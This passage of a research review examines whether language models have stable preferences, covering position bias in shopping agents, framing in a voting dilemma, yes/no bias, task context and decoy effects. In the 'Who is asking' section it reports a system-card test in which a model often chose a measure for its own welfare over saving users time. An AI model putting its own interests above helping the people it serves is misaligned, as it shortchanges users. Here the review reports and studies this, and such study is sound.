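Suppose a policy values job X 0.4 more than job Y, but X gains only 0.2 from coming first while Y gains 1.4. The log-odds of choosing the first job are then 0.6 when X is first and 1.0 when Y is first. Half the difference, which is the corrected preference for X, is −0.2, wrongly implying that the policy prefers Y.

The two answers cannot show this, because there are two measurements and three unknowns. Comparing many pairs may not help either. If each option has its own first-place bonus, the corrected gaps are the same as if each option's value were its true value plus half its bonus. Those sums put the options in a consistent order, so a test for cycles would find none. In the open models, at least 95 percent of the chains that Buchanan and Foster tested were free of cycles after correction. This is good evidence that some stable ordering fits the corrected scores, but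 weaker evidence that the ordering is independent of position.

A direct test for the problem could check whether position changes how strongly a model responds to each attribute. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, reports such a test for price and finds no distortion. Position could still change how strongly models respond to other attributes.

With public weights, researchers can average log-odds across the two orders, but with sampled answers they often average the shares of choices, which loses information when the position bias is large. Suppose a policy has a value gap of 1 in favour of X and a bonus of 5 for whichever option comes first, both in log-odds. It picks X 99.8 percent of the time when X is first and 1.8 percent of the time when X is second. The average is 51 percent, which looks like near-indifference, though without the bonus the policy would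 pick X 73 percent of the time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* therefore treats an estimate from balanced orders as a summary of the policy's behaviour rather than as the strength a cue would have without any position effect.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which models chose between texts, to see whether they favour their own writing. When the menu included a product description that Llama 3.1 70B had written, position decided 72 percent of its choices, compared with 26 percent for descriptions by other models. Its own descriptions won 63 percent of all trials, and it seemed to favour them less than other models' descriptions. Among the pairs where it chose the same text in both orders, its own descriptions won 83 percent, and it no longer seemed to favour them less. Balancing the order had not been enough to make the raw shares comparable, but excluding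 the pairs that position decided is an imperfect remedy because it probably discards many close calls.

### Reversals between unequal options

So far, position has had the most influence when the options are close. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found reversals that fit this pattern less well. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts also set a time horizon, a date by which the results would count. Each model answered 960 prompts, which also varied the order of the options, their labels (two sets) and the description of the situation (eight versions). For three of the models, the table gives the share of pairs in which the model chose the same payment in both orders.

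| Horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 6 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 years | 6% | 100% | 94% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 98% | 73% |

With no horizon, there is no right answer, and these three models mostly took the later payment in either order, but the choices of two smaller Claude models depended on the order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the later payment 94 percent of the time when it was listed second and 17 percent when it was listed first. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 100 and 23 percent. Both models were mostly picking the second option, though their averages across the two orders, 55 and 62 percent, could be mistaken for a mild preference for waiting.

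For horizons of one to five years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 almost always chose whichever option was listed first. This is odd because only the six-month payment can arrive in time, which makes it clearly the better option. Raising the later payment from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference, which suggests that the model wasn't weighing the payment's size against its delay and finding the two options nearly equal. The model may give no weight to the amount, or it may fail to connect the horizon with the delivery date and have no ranking to fall back on, but these choices alone don't tell us which.

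GPT-5.4 was instead least stable at 50 years, when both payments would arrive in time and the later one was at least five times as large.

When a model reverses its choice after the options swap places, the options may have been nearly tied for it, whatever their merits. But if the reversal is the only evidence of a tie, the claim that order matters most near ties is circular. Buchanan and Foster's comparison avoids this problem because the portfolios' returns and risks determined which menus were easy, whatever a model chose.

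### Agents that shop and trade

Order effects matter in practice when a model spends someone's money. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked at a screenshot of the page and bought one item. The researchers ran 500 scenarios for each of eight kinds of product, shuffling the positions and randomly varying the prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They then fitted a logit model in which each position adds a fixed amount to a product's score, much like the bonus b above.

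All three models favoured the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product there from the bottom row raised its chance of being chosen about as much as halving its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price rise of about 17 percent. The models differed more on columns. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. If Claude Sonnet 4 bought a product 4.5 percent of the time in the bottom right corner, the fitted statistical model predicts that it would buy the same product about five times as often near the middle of the top row.

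Strong position effects remained when the agents read a plain text list of the same products, so screenshots were not the cause. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the preference for the bottom row turned into one for the top row. Because the products were shuffled, a change in position bias explains this reversal much more simply than a change in what the model valued in a stapler or a washing machine.

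Allouah and colleagues also tested models on listings that were identical except that one was slightly better. When its only advantage was an average rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7 percent of the time. Larger differences in ratings greatly reduced such mistakes. In the portfolio experiment, position never led a model to reject a portfolio that was better in both respects, but the content there had an average effect of 6.1 log-odds. A large advantage seems to protect a choice from position effects, but being better in every respect seems to help little if the advantage is tiny. Some of the shopping failures, though, may have come from misreading the page rather than from position.

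Later audits mostly find smaller effects, with large exceptions. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, agents chose the first option in 56.3 percent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 percent when the cue under test was worth less than 3 percent of the price. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2 percent of the price for models whose choices responded to price, but more than 80 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, whose choices were largely unaffected by it. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that models recommended a hotel 2 to 4 percentage points less often when it was in a lower slot than when it was first. Most models were nearly neutral, but gemini-2.0-flash favored the first slot by about 26 points. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), which used tasks with a correct answer, manipulating position lowered Gemini-3-pro's accuracy from 95 to 94 percent in one test and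 raised it from 92 to 94 percent in another.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that most models showed little position bias when choosing from randomly ordered lists, and that human participants showed more.

Models seem to find it harder to ignore order when lists are long. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models picked from as many as 160 candidates, and most models concentrated their picks near the front of the list. Reversing the index numbers did not change this, so these models were responding to the order itself and not to low numbers.

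The order in which options arrive can also affect a model's choice, separately from their order on a page. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market developed at Microsoft, agents shopped for customers and exchanged messages with agents representing restaurants and contractors. Every model tested was severely biased towards the first proposal it received, which made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as offering better quality.

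That effect is much larger than most of those for lists, but it is weaker evidence about preferences. An agent that accepts the first offer may never have compared it with the second. Like Salant and Rubinstein's agent with a threshold, it could have a complete ordering and still buy the worse meal because it stops looking too soon. Testing whether it would also rank the two offers inconsistently would require showing it both at once, in both orders.

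### Near ties and missing rankings

If a model has a single preference ordering plus a bonus for position, the order of the options should matter most near ties, where the bonus can outweigh the difference in value. The portfolio results fit this pattern, and so do the shopping agents that relied more on position when the other cue was weak. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in models that act as judges, whose position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

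The simplest version of this account, with one constant bonus per model, fits less well. Dividing each model's average bonus in the portfolio experiment by its sensitivity to returns gives the bonus in units of roughly one percentage point of expected return. Ignoring the sign, the bonus is about 0.4 for Gemma 4, 1.0 for Qwen 3 8B and 4.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. Position should therefore decide the fewest trade-offs for Gemma 4 and the most for Llama 3.1 8B. It does decide the fewest for Gemma 4, at 4 percent, but it decides 20 percent for Qwen 3 8B and only 14 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The averages come from different menus, which may account for some of the mismatch. At the least, the bonus has to vary with the menu.

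A policy with preferential gaps could also produce these results if it ranked most trade-offs and had gaps only where return and risk roughly balance. If position filled those gaps, it would decide no easy choices, a few trade-offs, and many of the pairs with equal estimated utility, which is the pattern Buchanan and Foster found. A more extreme policy, which ranked two portfolios only when one was better on both return and risk and otherwise took the first, would not fit. Position would then decide none of the easy choices and all of the trade-offs, but the observed figure for trade-offs was 14 percent.

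Qwen 3 14B may use such a fallback rule, since position affected its choices far more when the portfolios were identical. But two identical portfolios are exactly tied under any complete ordering, so using a fallback there is not evidence that the model's preferences are incomplete. For that, we would need to see the same increase in reliance on position when the portfolios differ and the model cannot rank them.

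We can't tell by swapping the order whether a policy has one ordering and a position bonus or a preferential gap, because swapping doesn't change the options. Sweetening one option, or making it better, would help. If the policy has one ordering and a position bonus, even a small sweetening should shift the log-odds towards the improved option in both orders, and a large enough one should end the reversals. If it has a preferential gap, a small sweetening need not shift the log-odds. The first option could still win each time in both cases, so this test works best on models whose log-odds we can read.

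## What happens when the wording or the surrounding task changes?

Swapping the order of two options doesn't change the options themselves, but rewriting the question, asking for a price instead of a choice, or having the model choose while writing a news article might. These three changes all produce reversals, some of them much larger than most order effects. If a change alters what the model is choosing between, however, two different answers may still fit a single ranking.

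### When the context changes the options

The economist Amartya Sen described sensible people whose choices violate the weak axiom. In one example, a dinner guest takes an apple if the bowl holds two but goes without if it holds only one, because taking the last apple is rude. In another, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would go home if the acquaintance offered cocaine as well. The extra option doesn't change the tea, but it is evidence about the host.

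The usual repair is to describe the options more finely. If taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different outcomes, one ranking covers both of the guest's choices. But the philosopher John Broome pointed out that this repair works for any set of choices, so transitivity would rule nothing out. The earlier circular choices were X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. If doing X when Y was available and doing X when Z was available count as different outcomes, and likewise for Y and Z, then each choice compares two outcomes that appear in no other choice, and the circle is gone.

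Broome imagines a man called Maurice who would rather visit Rome than climb mountains, rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather climb than stay at home, because staying at home when he could be climbing would be cowardly. Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Under that rule, staying at home might count as a different outcome when it is cowardly, but an option would not count as different because it came first in a list.

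This rule doesn't help much with a trained policy unless we already know what it is rational for the policy to care about. A more practical check is whether the finer description predicts anything new. Sen's guest should take the last apple once she hears there are more in the kitchen. If a model keeps reversing its choice after the experimenter removes the feature that supposedly explains the reversal, the finer description is only a new label for the data.

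Logically equivalent sentences can also convey different information, which the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call information leakage. People tend to call a glass half full if it was empty before and half empty if it was full, so the speaker's wording gives a listener evidence about the glass's earlier state. Language models learned from text whose writers chose their words for such reasons, so the models have probably picked up some of these connections.

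A fair test of context-free preference must therefore use prompts that describe the same consequences, with neither giving extra evidence about them. The model must answer on behalf of the same person and for the same purpose each time. If one prompt asks for a price and the other for a choice, we also need a sound rule for converting between them. Some of these conditions are easy to meet. For instance, an experimenter could keep the wording from giving extra evidence by telling the model that a coin toss decided which wording it saw.

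### Two prompts about one vote

The most striking effect of rewording comes from a voting dilemma. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave two versions of it to 82 models from 11 families, 20 times each. In the first version, every living human must choose A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half choose B. In the second, people who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. In both versions, the model has to say what it would choose if it were a living person.

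The models chose B in 4.3 percent of the 1,640 responses to the first version and 68.8 percent of the 1,640 responses to the second. Without refusals and other unusable answers, the figures are 4.5 and 76.5 percent.

Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent. Here is what each one states outright:

| Your choice | Share choosing B | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
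| A | Under half | You survive | Not stated |
| A | Over half | You survive | You survive |
| B | Under half | You die | You die |
| B | Over half | Not stated | You survive |

The rows match if a reader fills in the blanks sensibly, except in an exact tie, for which the second version has no rule. But the reader has to infer different things in each version, because the first doesn't state that B can save everyone and the second doesn't state that A is always safe.

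Even if we grant the equivalence, the test has a deeper problem because the best choice depends on what other people will do. Suppose a policy values everyone's survival, including its own. If few others are going to choose B, choosing it loses a life without helping anyone. If most others are, choosing B is safe and may help. So a policy can choose A in the first version and B in the second with the same values, if it expects the other voters to read the same words and respond to their emphasis. If the other voters were these models, that expectation would be correct, since B would have lost the first vote and won the second. The wording is evidence about the other people involved, like the cocaine in Sen's example.

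Reasoning seems to shrink the effect. In responses with a reasoning trace, B's share was 0.3 percent in the first version and 25.4 percent in the second, a difference of 25 points. In the other responses, it was 5.4 and 81.1 percent, a difference of 76 points. Working through the rules may lead a model to conclude that, in either version, choosing A is never worse for the person who chooses it. But Wang and Zhang did not assign reasoning at random, so other differences between the models may explain the result.

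The effect also varied widely between model families. The three Mistral models never chose B in the first version and always chose it in the second, while the three DeepSeek models' rate of choosing B rose only from 25 to 35 percent, which could be chance. Because each version had a single wording and the temperature was close to zero, the 3,280 responses are effectively evidence about 82 models and one pair of prompts. They show that emphasis can change what models do in a dilemma, but they are weak evidence that the models lack a stable ranking of the outcomes.

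### Approving and opposing

Yes/no questions allow a tighter comparison. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that models too often give the same answer when asked whether they approve of a course of action and, separately, whether they oppose it. They found this yes-no bias far stronger than people's sensitivity to framing. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tried to find its cause with 1.35 million trials on ten recent models, some at several reasoning settings. The models judged 20 moral dilemmas, each a choice between doing some harm for the greater good and following a moral rule.

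Someone with no view on a dilemma can truthfully say no both when asked if they approve and when asked if they oppose. A model that does the same might therefore be reporting a gap in its preferences rather than showing a bias. Huang's design helps to distinguish the two. An ordinary "no" combines a negative verdict, a particular word and a place in the list of answers. Huang varied the question and the order of the answers independently, then gave the affirmative and negative verdicts neutral labels such as A and B. This gives separate estimates for the effects of verdict, word and position, each on a scale from −1 to 1.

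Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off answered no to almost everything, with a total pull of −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from its position. With neutral labels, its pull towards either verdict was indistinguishable from zero. A model with no preference should presumably have kept choosing the negative verdict under any label, so this model's double noes look like a habit involving the word "no" rather than a missing preference. This reading is tentative because Huang had fewer usable answers from this model than planned.

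GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, showed the reverse pattern. Its total pull was only −0.08, and it would have passed an ordinary test that flips the question and the order of the answers. But with neutral labels, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. In a yes/no question, the word "yes" always comes with the affirmative verdict, so a pull away from the word could hide a pull towards the verdict. Averaging over answer order can't correct this bias.

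Huang also measured each model's stance without yes/no questions, by asking it to rate how acceptable each course of action was and subtracting one rating from the other, which again gives a value from −1 to 1. The 24 rating forms differed in scale, wording and which end of the scale was favourable. Results from equivalent forms typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21, while the pulls in yes/no answers reached 0.9. When the models instead wrote a decision in their own words and another model classified it, the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings.

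So a model can contradict itself on yes/no questions and still have a fairly stable stance. Huang's formula for the probability of endorsing one course of action in the two forms of a question is

P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where θ is the stance, m is the push from the form of the question, s is how gradually answers shift as the stance changes, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. This is the same structure as a value gap plus a position bonus. It fits the account of one ordering with a presentation bias, at least for comparisons between two courses of action in the same dilemma. It says less about dilemmas where the stance is close to zero. There the model could be indifferent or have a preferential gap, and a rating scale gives the same middling answer for both.

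### Choosing, pricing and stating principles

An experimenter can also keep the options the same and ask for a different kind of answer, such as a price instead of a choice. Some recent language models show the same reversals as the gamblers in the casino experiment when they choose and set prices in separate sessions. The reversals become less common with more reasoning but don't disappear, and they are rare when one bet is better in every respect. One explanation, also found in research on people, is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while pricing draws attention to the size of the prize.

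*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the prices a model gives at least agree with one another. The researchers gave six models a short description of someone's priorities, such as keeping a fare low, and asked them questions about flights, apartments or hotels. In one question, they asked for the most this person would pay for an item. In another, they showed two offers with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

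If a dollar is always worth the same to the person, the answers should satisfy

r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

where U(x) and U(y) are the most the person would pay for each item, p and q are the listed prices, and r is the change in the second price. Suppose the person would pay up to $300 for flight x and $400 for flight y, and the flights cost $250 and $320. They gain $50 from the first and $80 from the second, so the second could cost $30 more before they stopped preferring it.

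Ford and colleagues compared these two ways of estimating r for 48 pairs of offers per model, averaging 15 answers to each question. They also compared the direct answer for a pair with the sum of two steps through an intermediate offer, which uses only the question about price changes. The table shows how often the two estimates differed by more than sampling error, and how often they clearly favoured different offers.

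| Model | Item prices against price changes: differ | Favour different offers | Direct against two steps: differ | Favour different offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 68.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 53.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 38.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 55.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 6.2% | 0% |

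The large percentages are evidence against a single set of dollar values, but an agent can have a complete ordering of offers without dollar amounts that add up, so the reversals matter more for our question. Even a reversal conflicts with a complete ordering only if the value of a dollar stays roughly constant, which is less plausible for an apartment at $3,400 a month than for a cheap flight. The models were also answering for a stranger described in one or two sentences, so their figures may disagree because they guessed differently each time, whatever their own preferences.

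Still, the estimates in the last column, where the kind of question stays the same, rarely favour different offers. This resembles the casino result, in which few reversals involved a cycle. It hints that each way of asking elicits a fairly consistent order, and that these orders differ somewhat from each other. The dollar amounts are far from perfectly consistent, however. In a separate test, splitting a change into 16 small steps instead of two raised the average error for every model, in one case from 8 to 36 percent of the price.

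The principles models state appear to be a poor guide to their choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and then gave them specific cases in which they had to choose. For GPT-4.1, the share of answers following a given principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general question and the cases. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average difference was 36 points. They excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it mostly refused to take sides on the general questions.

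Many of these comparisons don't test the same preference twice. For example, one general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching cases, the model is told that it is Peter or Kate and asked which of two people it likes. The general question is about what most people do, not what the model prefers, so a model can answer that most people put looks first and then choose the richer partner without contradicting itself.

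The moral cases have a different problem. GPT-4.1 said that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it would steer a car into one person to spare five, but not into two. This is a strange place to draw the line, but it is compatible with a complete ordering, which can rank killing one person as better than letting five die, and letting five die as better than killing two.

The comparison between Peter and Kate is better controlled, because both are offered the same two combinations of income and looks. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive candidate as Peter and the better-paid one as Kate. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and did not mention gender. This is good evidence that the model applied a stereotype and that its explanation was unreliable, but it was playing two different people and had no reason to give them the same tastes.

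### The same choice inside another task

In ordinary use, models rarely face a bare choice between two options, because they are usually doing some other task when they choose. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether that task affects the choice. They collected over 1.2 million decisions from five models. Four versions of each prompt set the model a writing task (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script) and required it to reason within that task before choosing. A fifth, "neutral" version set no task.

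In their first experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had models compare 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two, democracy and life expectancy, were more factual. Context significantly changed the choices in 37 percent of the 300 combinations of a model, a trait and two contexts. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent. For Llama 3.3 70B, paraphrasing the question produced a significant change in 10 percent of comparisons and altering the temperature in 5 percent, against 37 percent for the context. The researchers counted only decisions that stayed the same when the order of the options was reversed, which excluded choices decided by position.

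The second experiment used 50 outcomes, including sums of money, lives saved in different regions, a nuclear war and the model's own replacement. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a value to each outcome in each context. The overall ranking barely changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical ranking. Yet 61 percent of outcomes significantly changed rank between at least one pair of contexts. The rates at which the models traded one outcome for another also shifted. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Trhlik and colleagues adapted their method from Mazeika and co-workers, who had checked that such values survive rewording and translation but had not tested a change of task.

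The figure of 2.47 is the ratio of the largest to the smallest of five estimates, so sampling error would push it above 1 even if the context made no difference. The typical shift between two contexts was smaller, at 1.55. Exchange rates also become unstable when one of the outcomes is worth little more than no change. And a rate can double without changing the ranking of the outcomes.

Some important rankings did change with the context. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog script and for none in the other three contexts. Sonnet 4.6 was the most context-sensitive of the five models, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least.

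As with position, a moderate shift in each option's value would explain why the overall ranking is stable while closely ranked options swap places. Unlike the effect of position, the effect of context depends on the content of the options. Relative to its own average, each of the five models favoured Global South countries more in vlog scripts and Global North countries more in the neutral version.

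That makes this bias much harder to remove. A menu of two options has only two orders, and averaging over them treats both equally. Tasks have no such natural set to average over, so the result would depend on which ones a researcher included and how they weighted each. We also can't treat the neutral version as the correct measurement. In the second experiment it was the second most divergent context, after Reddit, and the models' reasoning in it resembled a formal essay.

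Sen's point also has most force here. A model that has to say, in the middle of a Reddit post, which country has cooler people may be choosing a line that suits the post. Its options are then two versions of the post, and the version that is better for Reddit may be worse for a school essay. The model could therefore have stable preferences about what to write for whom. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. They say their conclusion holds either way. This is right if the conclusion is that measured preferences depend on context, but not if it is that the model has no underlying ranking.

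The factual questions partly test this reply, because the country with the higher life expectancy is the same in a news article and in a vlog. The context still significantly changed the choices in 31 percent of comparisons on the two factual traits, compared with 40 percent on matters of taste. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for almost half of the factual changes. Suiting the audience is a weak reason to change a factual answer, so at least some of the context effect probably doesn't come from the options being legitimately different.

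However, the average gap in rank between northern and southern countries moved less across contexts on factual traits (0.4 places) than on taste (1.9 places). The reply predicts this difference, but it would also appear if factual questions produced fewer near-ties.

### Who is asking

Who asks the question can matter as much as the task. Trhlik and colleagues cite a test from the system card (a report on a model's behaviour and risks) that Anthropic, Claude's developer, published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In the test, models chose between having Anthropic adopt some measure for their own welfare and being helpful in a small way, such as saving a user several hours. When asked plainly, Claude Mythos Preview chose the welfare measure 59 percent of the time.

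The share rose when the prompt attributed the question to the company's model welfare team, and also when it added that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The card gives conflicting accounts of which version produced 83 percent and which produced 91. For Claude Opus 4.6, the shares were 47 percent for the plain question, 80 percent with the welfare team and 90 percent with the note about training, so the 83 percent probably came from the welfare team version.

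Anthropic also put each choice to the models 30 times, varying the wording and order, and Claude Mythos Preview departed from its majority answer only 8 percent of the time. Sensitivity to wording therefore does not fully explain why its choices shifted depending on who was asking.

Whether this counts against a context-free preference depends on what the model can reasonably infer from who is asking. A question from the welfare team doesn't change either outcome, but it may raise the chance that the measure is really on offer, or that the questioner hopes to hear yes. The note about training also gives the model a reason to revise its answer, and even a person with settled values might change their mind on hearing it. A fairer test would name the same team in every prompt, omit any claim about what models tend to undervalue, and vary only the wording.

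The system card also reports an experiment much closer to our choice between two jobs. Claude Mythos Preview chose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 3,600, and Anthropic ranked the tasks from its choices. Anthropic then changed the prompt to say that other agents would do the leftover tasks, to put the question more casually, or to ask which task seemed most enjoyable or engaging. The new rankings correlated with the original at between 0.73 and 0.89, which suggests that the ranking is mostly stable across frames, though many individual pairs could still reverse. The correlation fell to 0.48 when the prompt asked which task seemed most helpful, but what a model thinks would help is a different question from what it wants to do, so this drop is not a sign of instability.

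A similar contrast could test the reply about Reddit posts. An experimenter could interrupt the model partway through its post or essay, ask which option it would choose itself, and say that the answer will not appear in the text. If the choices then agreed across tasks, the original reversals would have come from choosing different things to write. If the choices still varied with the task, it would be hard to maintain that the options had differed between tasks, and the model's ranking, if it has one, would depend on what it was writing.

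## What happens when another option is added?

Adding a third job to a menu leaves the first two jobs unchanged. The new job may still give information about them, as the offer of cocaine did about the tea, but if it is plainly worse than both, there is little reason for a policy with a context-free ranking to change its choice. Researchers test three conditions in such experiments. Failures of these conditions differ greatly in what they prove, and the failure that proves least is compatible with a perfectly stable ranking.

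### What each failure rules out

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the easiest condition to break. It requires that adding a third option leave the odds between the first two unchanged. Adding a near-copy of one option is enough to violate it, as with "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus. The drivers keep driving and the bus riders split evenly between the two buses, so the shares become 50, 25 and 25 percent. The odds of car against red bus rise from 1 to 2, although no commuter's ranking has changed.

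This explanation is weaker for a language model that answers with a single token. Its sampling noise is independent for each option, so if the car and the two buses had equal, fixed scores, each would get a third of the choices and the odds between the car and either bus would stay at 1. If the odds change, the model's scores must have changed with the menu, though perhaps not by enough to alter their order. A model that reasons before it answers is more like the commuters, because reasoning that ends in "take the bus" makes both buses more likely to be chosen.

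Regularity is a weaker requirement, that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one already there, so its failure is stronger evidence against context-free preferences. The bus example satisfies it, since no existing option's share went up. Suppose instead that a decoy, an option worse than a particular target in every respect, raises the target's share from 50 to 65 percent. If the choices came from a fixed mix of orderings, every ordering under which the target wins the larger menu would also put it above its original rival, so its share could not have risen. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026), a theoretical paper on attention and choice, notes that the random utility model satisfies regularity.

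A failure of regularity therefore rules out a fixed ranking with noise that doesn't depend on the menu, but not a ranking with a bias that depends on the decoy or with noise that shrinks as the menu grows. Less noise could turn a 60–40 split into 65–35, but it could not change a 50–50 split.

When almost nobody picks the new option, a noticeable violation of IIA also violates regularity. The original two options still share nearly all the choices, so if the odds between them change noticeably, one of them must be chosen more often than before.

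The third condition is the weak axiom, which a policy violates if it always picks X from {X, Y} and always picks Y once Z is available. Y's share then rises from 0 to 100 percent, the largest possible failure of regularity. A reversal in a policy's most common answer is much weaker evidence against context-free preferences than a reversal that happens every time. If 55 percent of commuters take the red bus and 45 percent drive, adding the blue bus leaves each bus with 27.5 percent and makes driving the most common choice, though again no commuter has changed their ranking.

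### A third portfolio worse than both

Buchanan and Foster tested IIA by adding a portfolio that was worse than the original two on both return and risk. They measured D, the change in the log-odds between the original two after correcting for position, and converted it into an index,

2 / (1 + exp|D|)

which is 1 when the odds stay the same. All twelve models fell short of 1, with averages ranging from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A uniform shift of 2.7 in log-odds would give an index of 0.122, and a shift that large multiplies or divides the odds by 15.

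Buchanan and Foster conclude that the strength of the models' preferences changes but the ordering stays largely stable, so the instability is visible only when a model is nearly indifferent between the options. Their index cannot confirm that the ordering is stable, because it treats a fall in the odds from 100 to 10 the same as a fall from 3 to 0.3, though only the second reverses the preference. Their evidence for a stable ordering comes mainly from menus of two, where the models almost always chose transitively.

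They also write that low IIA scores go strongly with position bias. Across the twelve models, however, the correlation between the two indices is only about 0.24. Among the seven open models, the index is much more closely related to how large a model's scores are in general. Ranking these models by how strongly their log-odds respond to returns gives almost exactly the reverse of their ranking on the IIA index. Some of the variation between models is therefore a matter of scale, and dividing by that response gives a different picture:

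| Model | IIA index | Implied shift in log-odds | Shift in percentage points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.12 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.16 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned towards a utility function | 0.36 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| The same, also tuned for stable odds | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The conversions are rough because they start from an average of the index, but they suggest that Llama 3.1 8B has the best score partly because it barely responds to anything. Relative to each model's sensitivity to returns, the useless third portfolio affected Llama more than Gemma 4. For the four OpenAI and Anthropic models, sampling error alone would push the index below 1, because Buchanan and Foster estimated those models' odds from sampled answers and the index uses the absolute size of D.

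The last two rows come from their fine-tuning experiment. Training Llama 3.1 8B towards chosen log-odds for pairs of portfolios gave it an accurate risk attitude, but its odds between two portfolios still changed when a third was added. Penalising that change and adding more training examples nearly eliminated the effect. So a model can learn a ranking from pairs without learning to apply it as strongly in larger menus, but training can teach that too.

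### Near-copies and unrelated labels

The most careful of these tests used questions with right answers. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. Jev sorted news stories by topic and messages, such as those to a bank, by what the sender wanted. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model.

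For each text, they had Jev choose between the correct label and the strongest wrong one. They then added a third label, which could be from an unrelated subject, picked at random, similar to one of the first two, or a paraphrase of the wrong one. They balanced the order of the labels. Because Jev gives slightly different probabilities when it receives the same question twice, they ran every list twice and subtracted the noise.

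Every kind of added label moved the odds. On texts where both original labels had a real chance, the typical shift in log-odds was 0.20 to 0.52 in the two main datasets, compared with run-to-run noise of 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.3 would move a probability of 70 percent to about 63 or 76 percent, depending on its direction.

Rajput and colleagues tested only IIA and left regularity for future work, but their figures imply that regularity failed too. Adding labels from an unrelated subject shifted the odds between the original labels by 0.20 to 0.23, even though the new labels received at most 0.1 percent of the probability. Near an even split, that shift moves about 5 percentage points from one original label to the other, far more than the new label received.

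The evidence on outright reversals is weaker. On the banking texts, Jev's top choice changed in 5 to 6 percent of cases after most additions and in 15 percent when the added option was a paraphrase, compared with 1 percent between identical calls. The first two figures count a change in either of two orderings, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Because Jev's answers vary even between identical calls, these changes are not the repeatable reversals that would violate the weak axiom.

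The paraphrase is a version of the blue bus. This is what happened on average, beside what IIA and the bus example would predict:

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| After | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |
| Predicted by IIA | about 49% | about 25.5% | about 25.5% |
| Predicted by the bus example | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |

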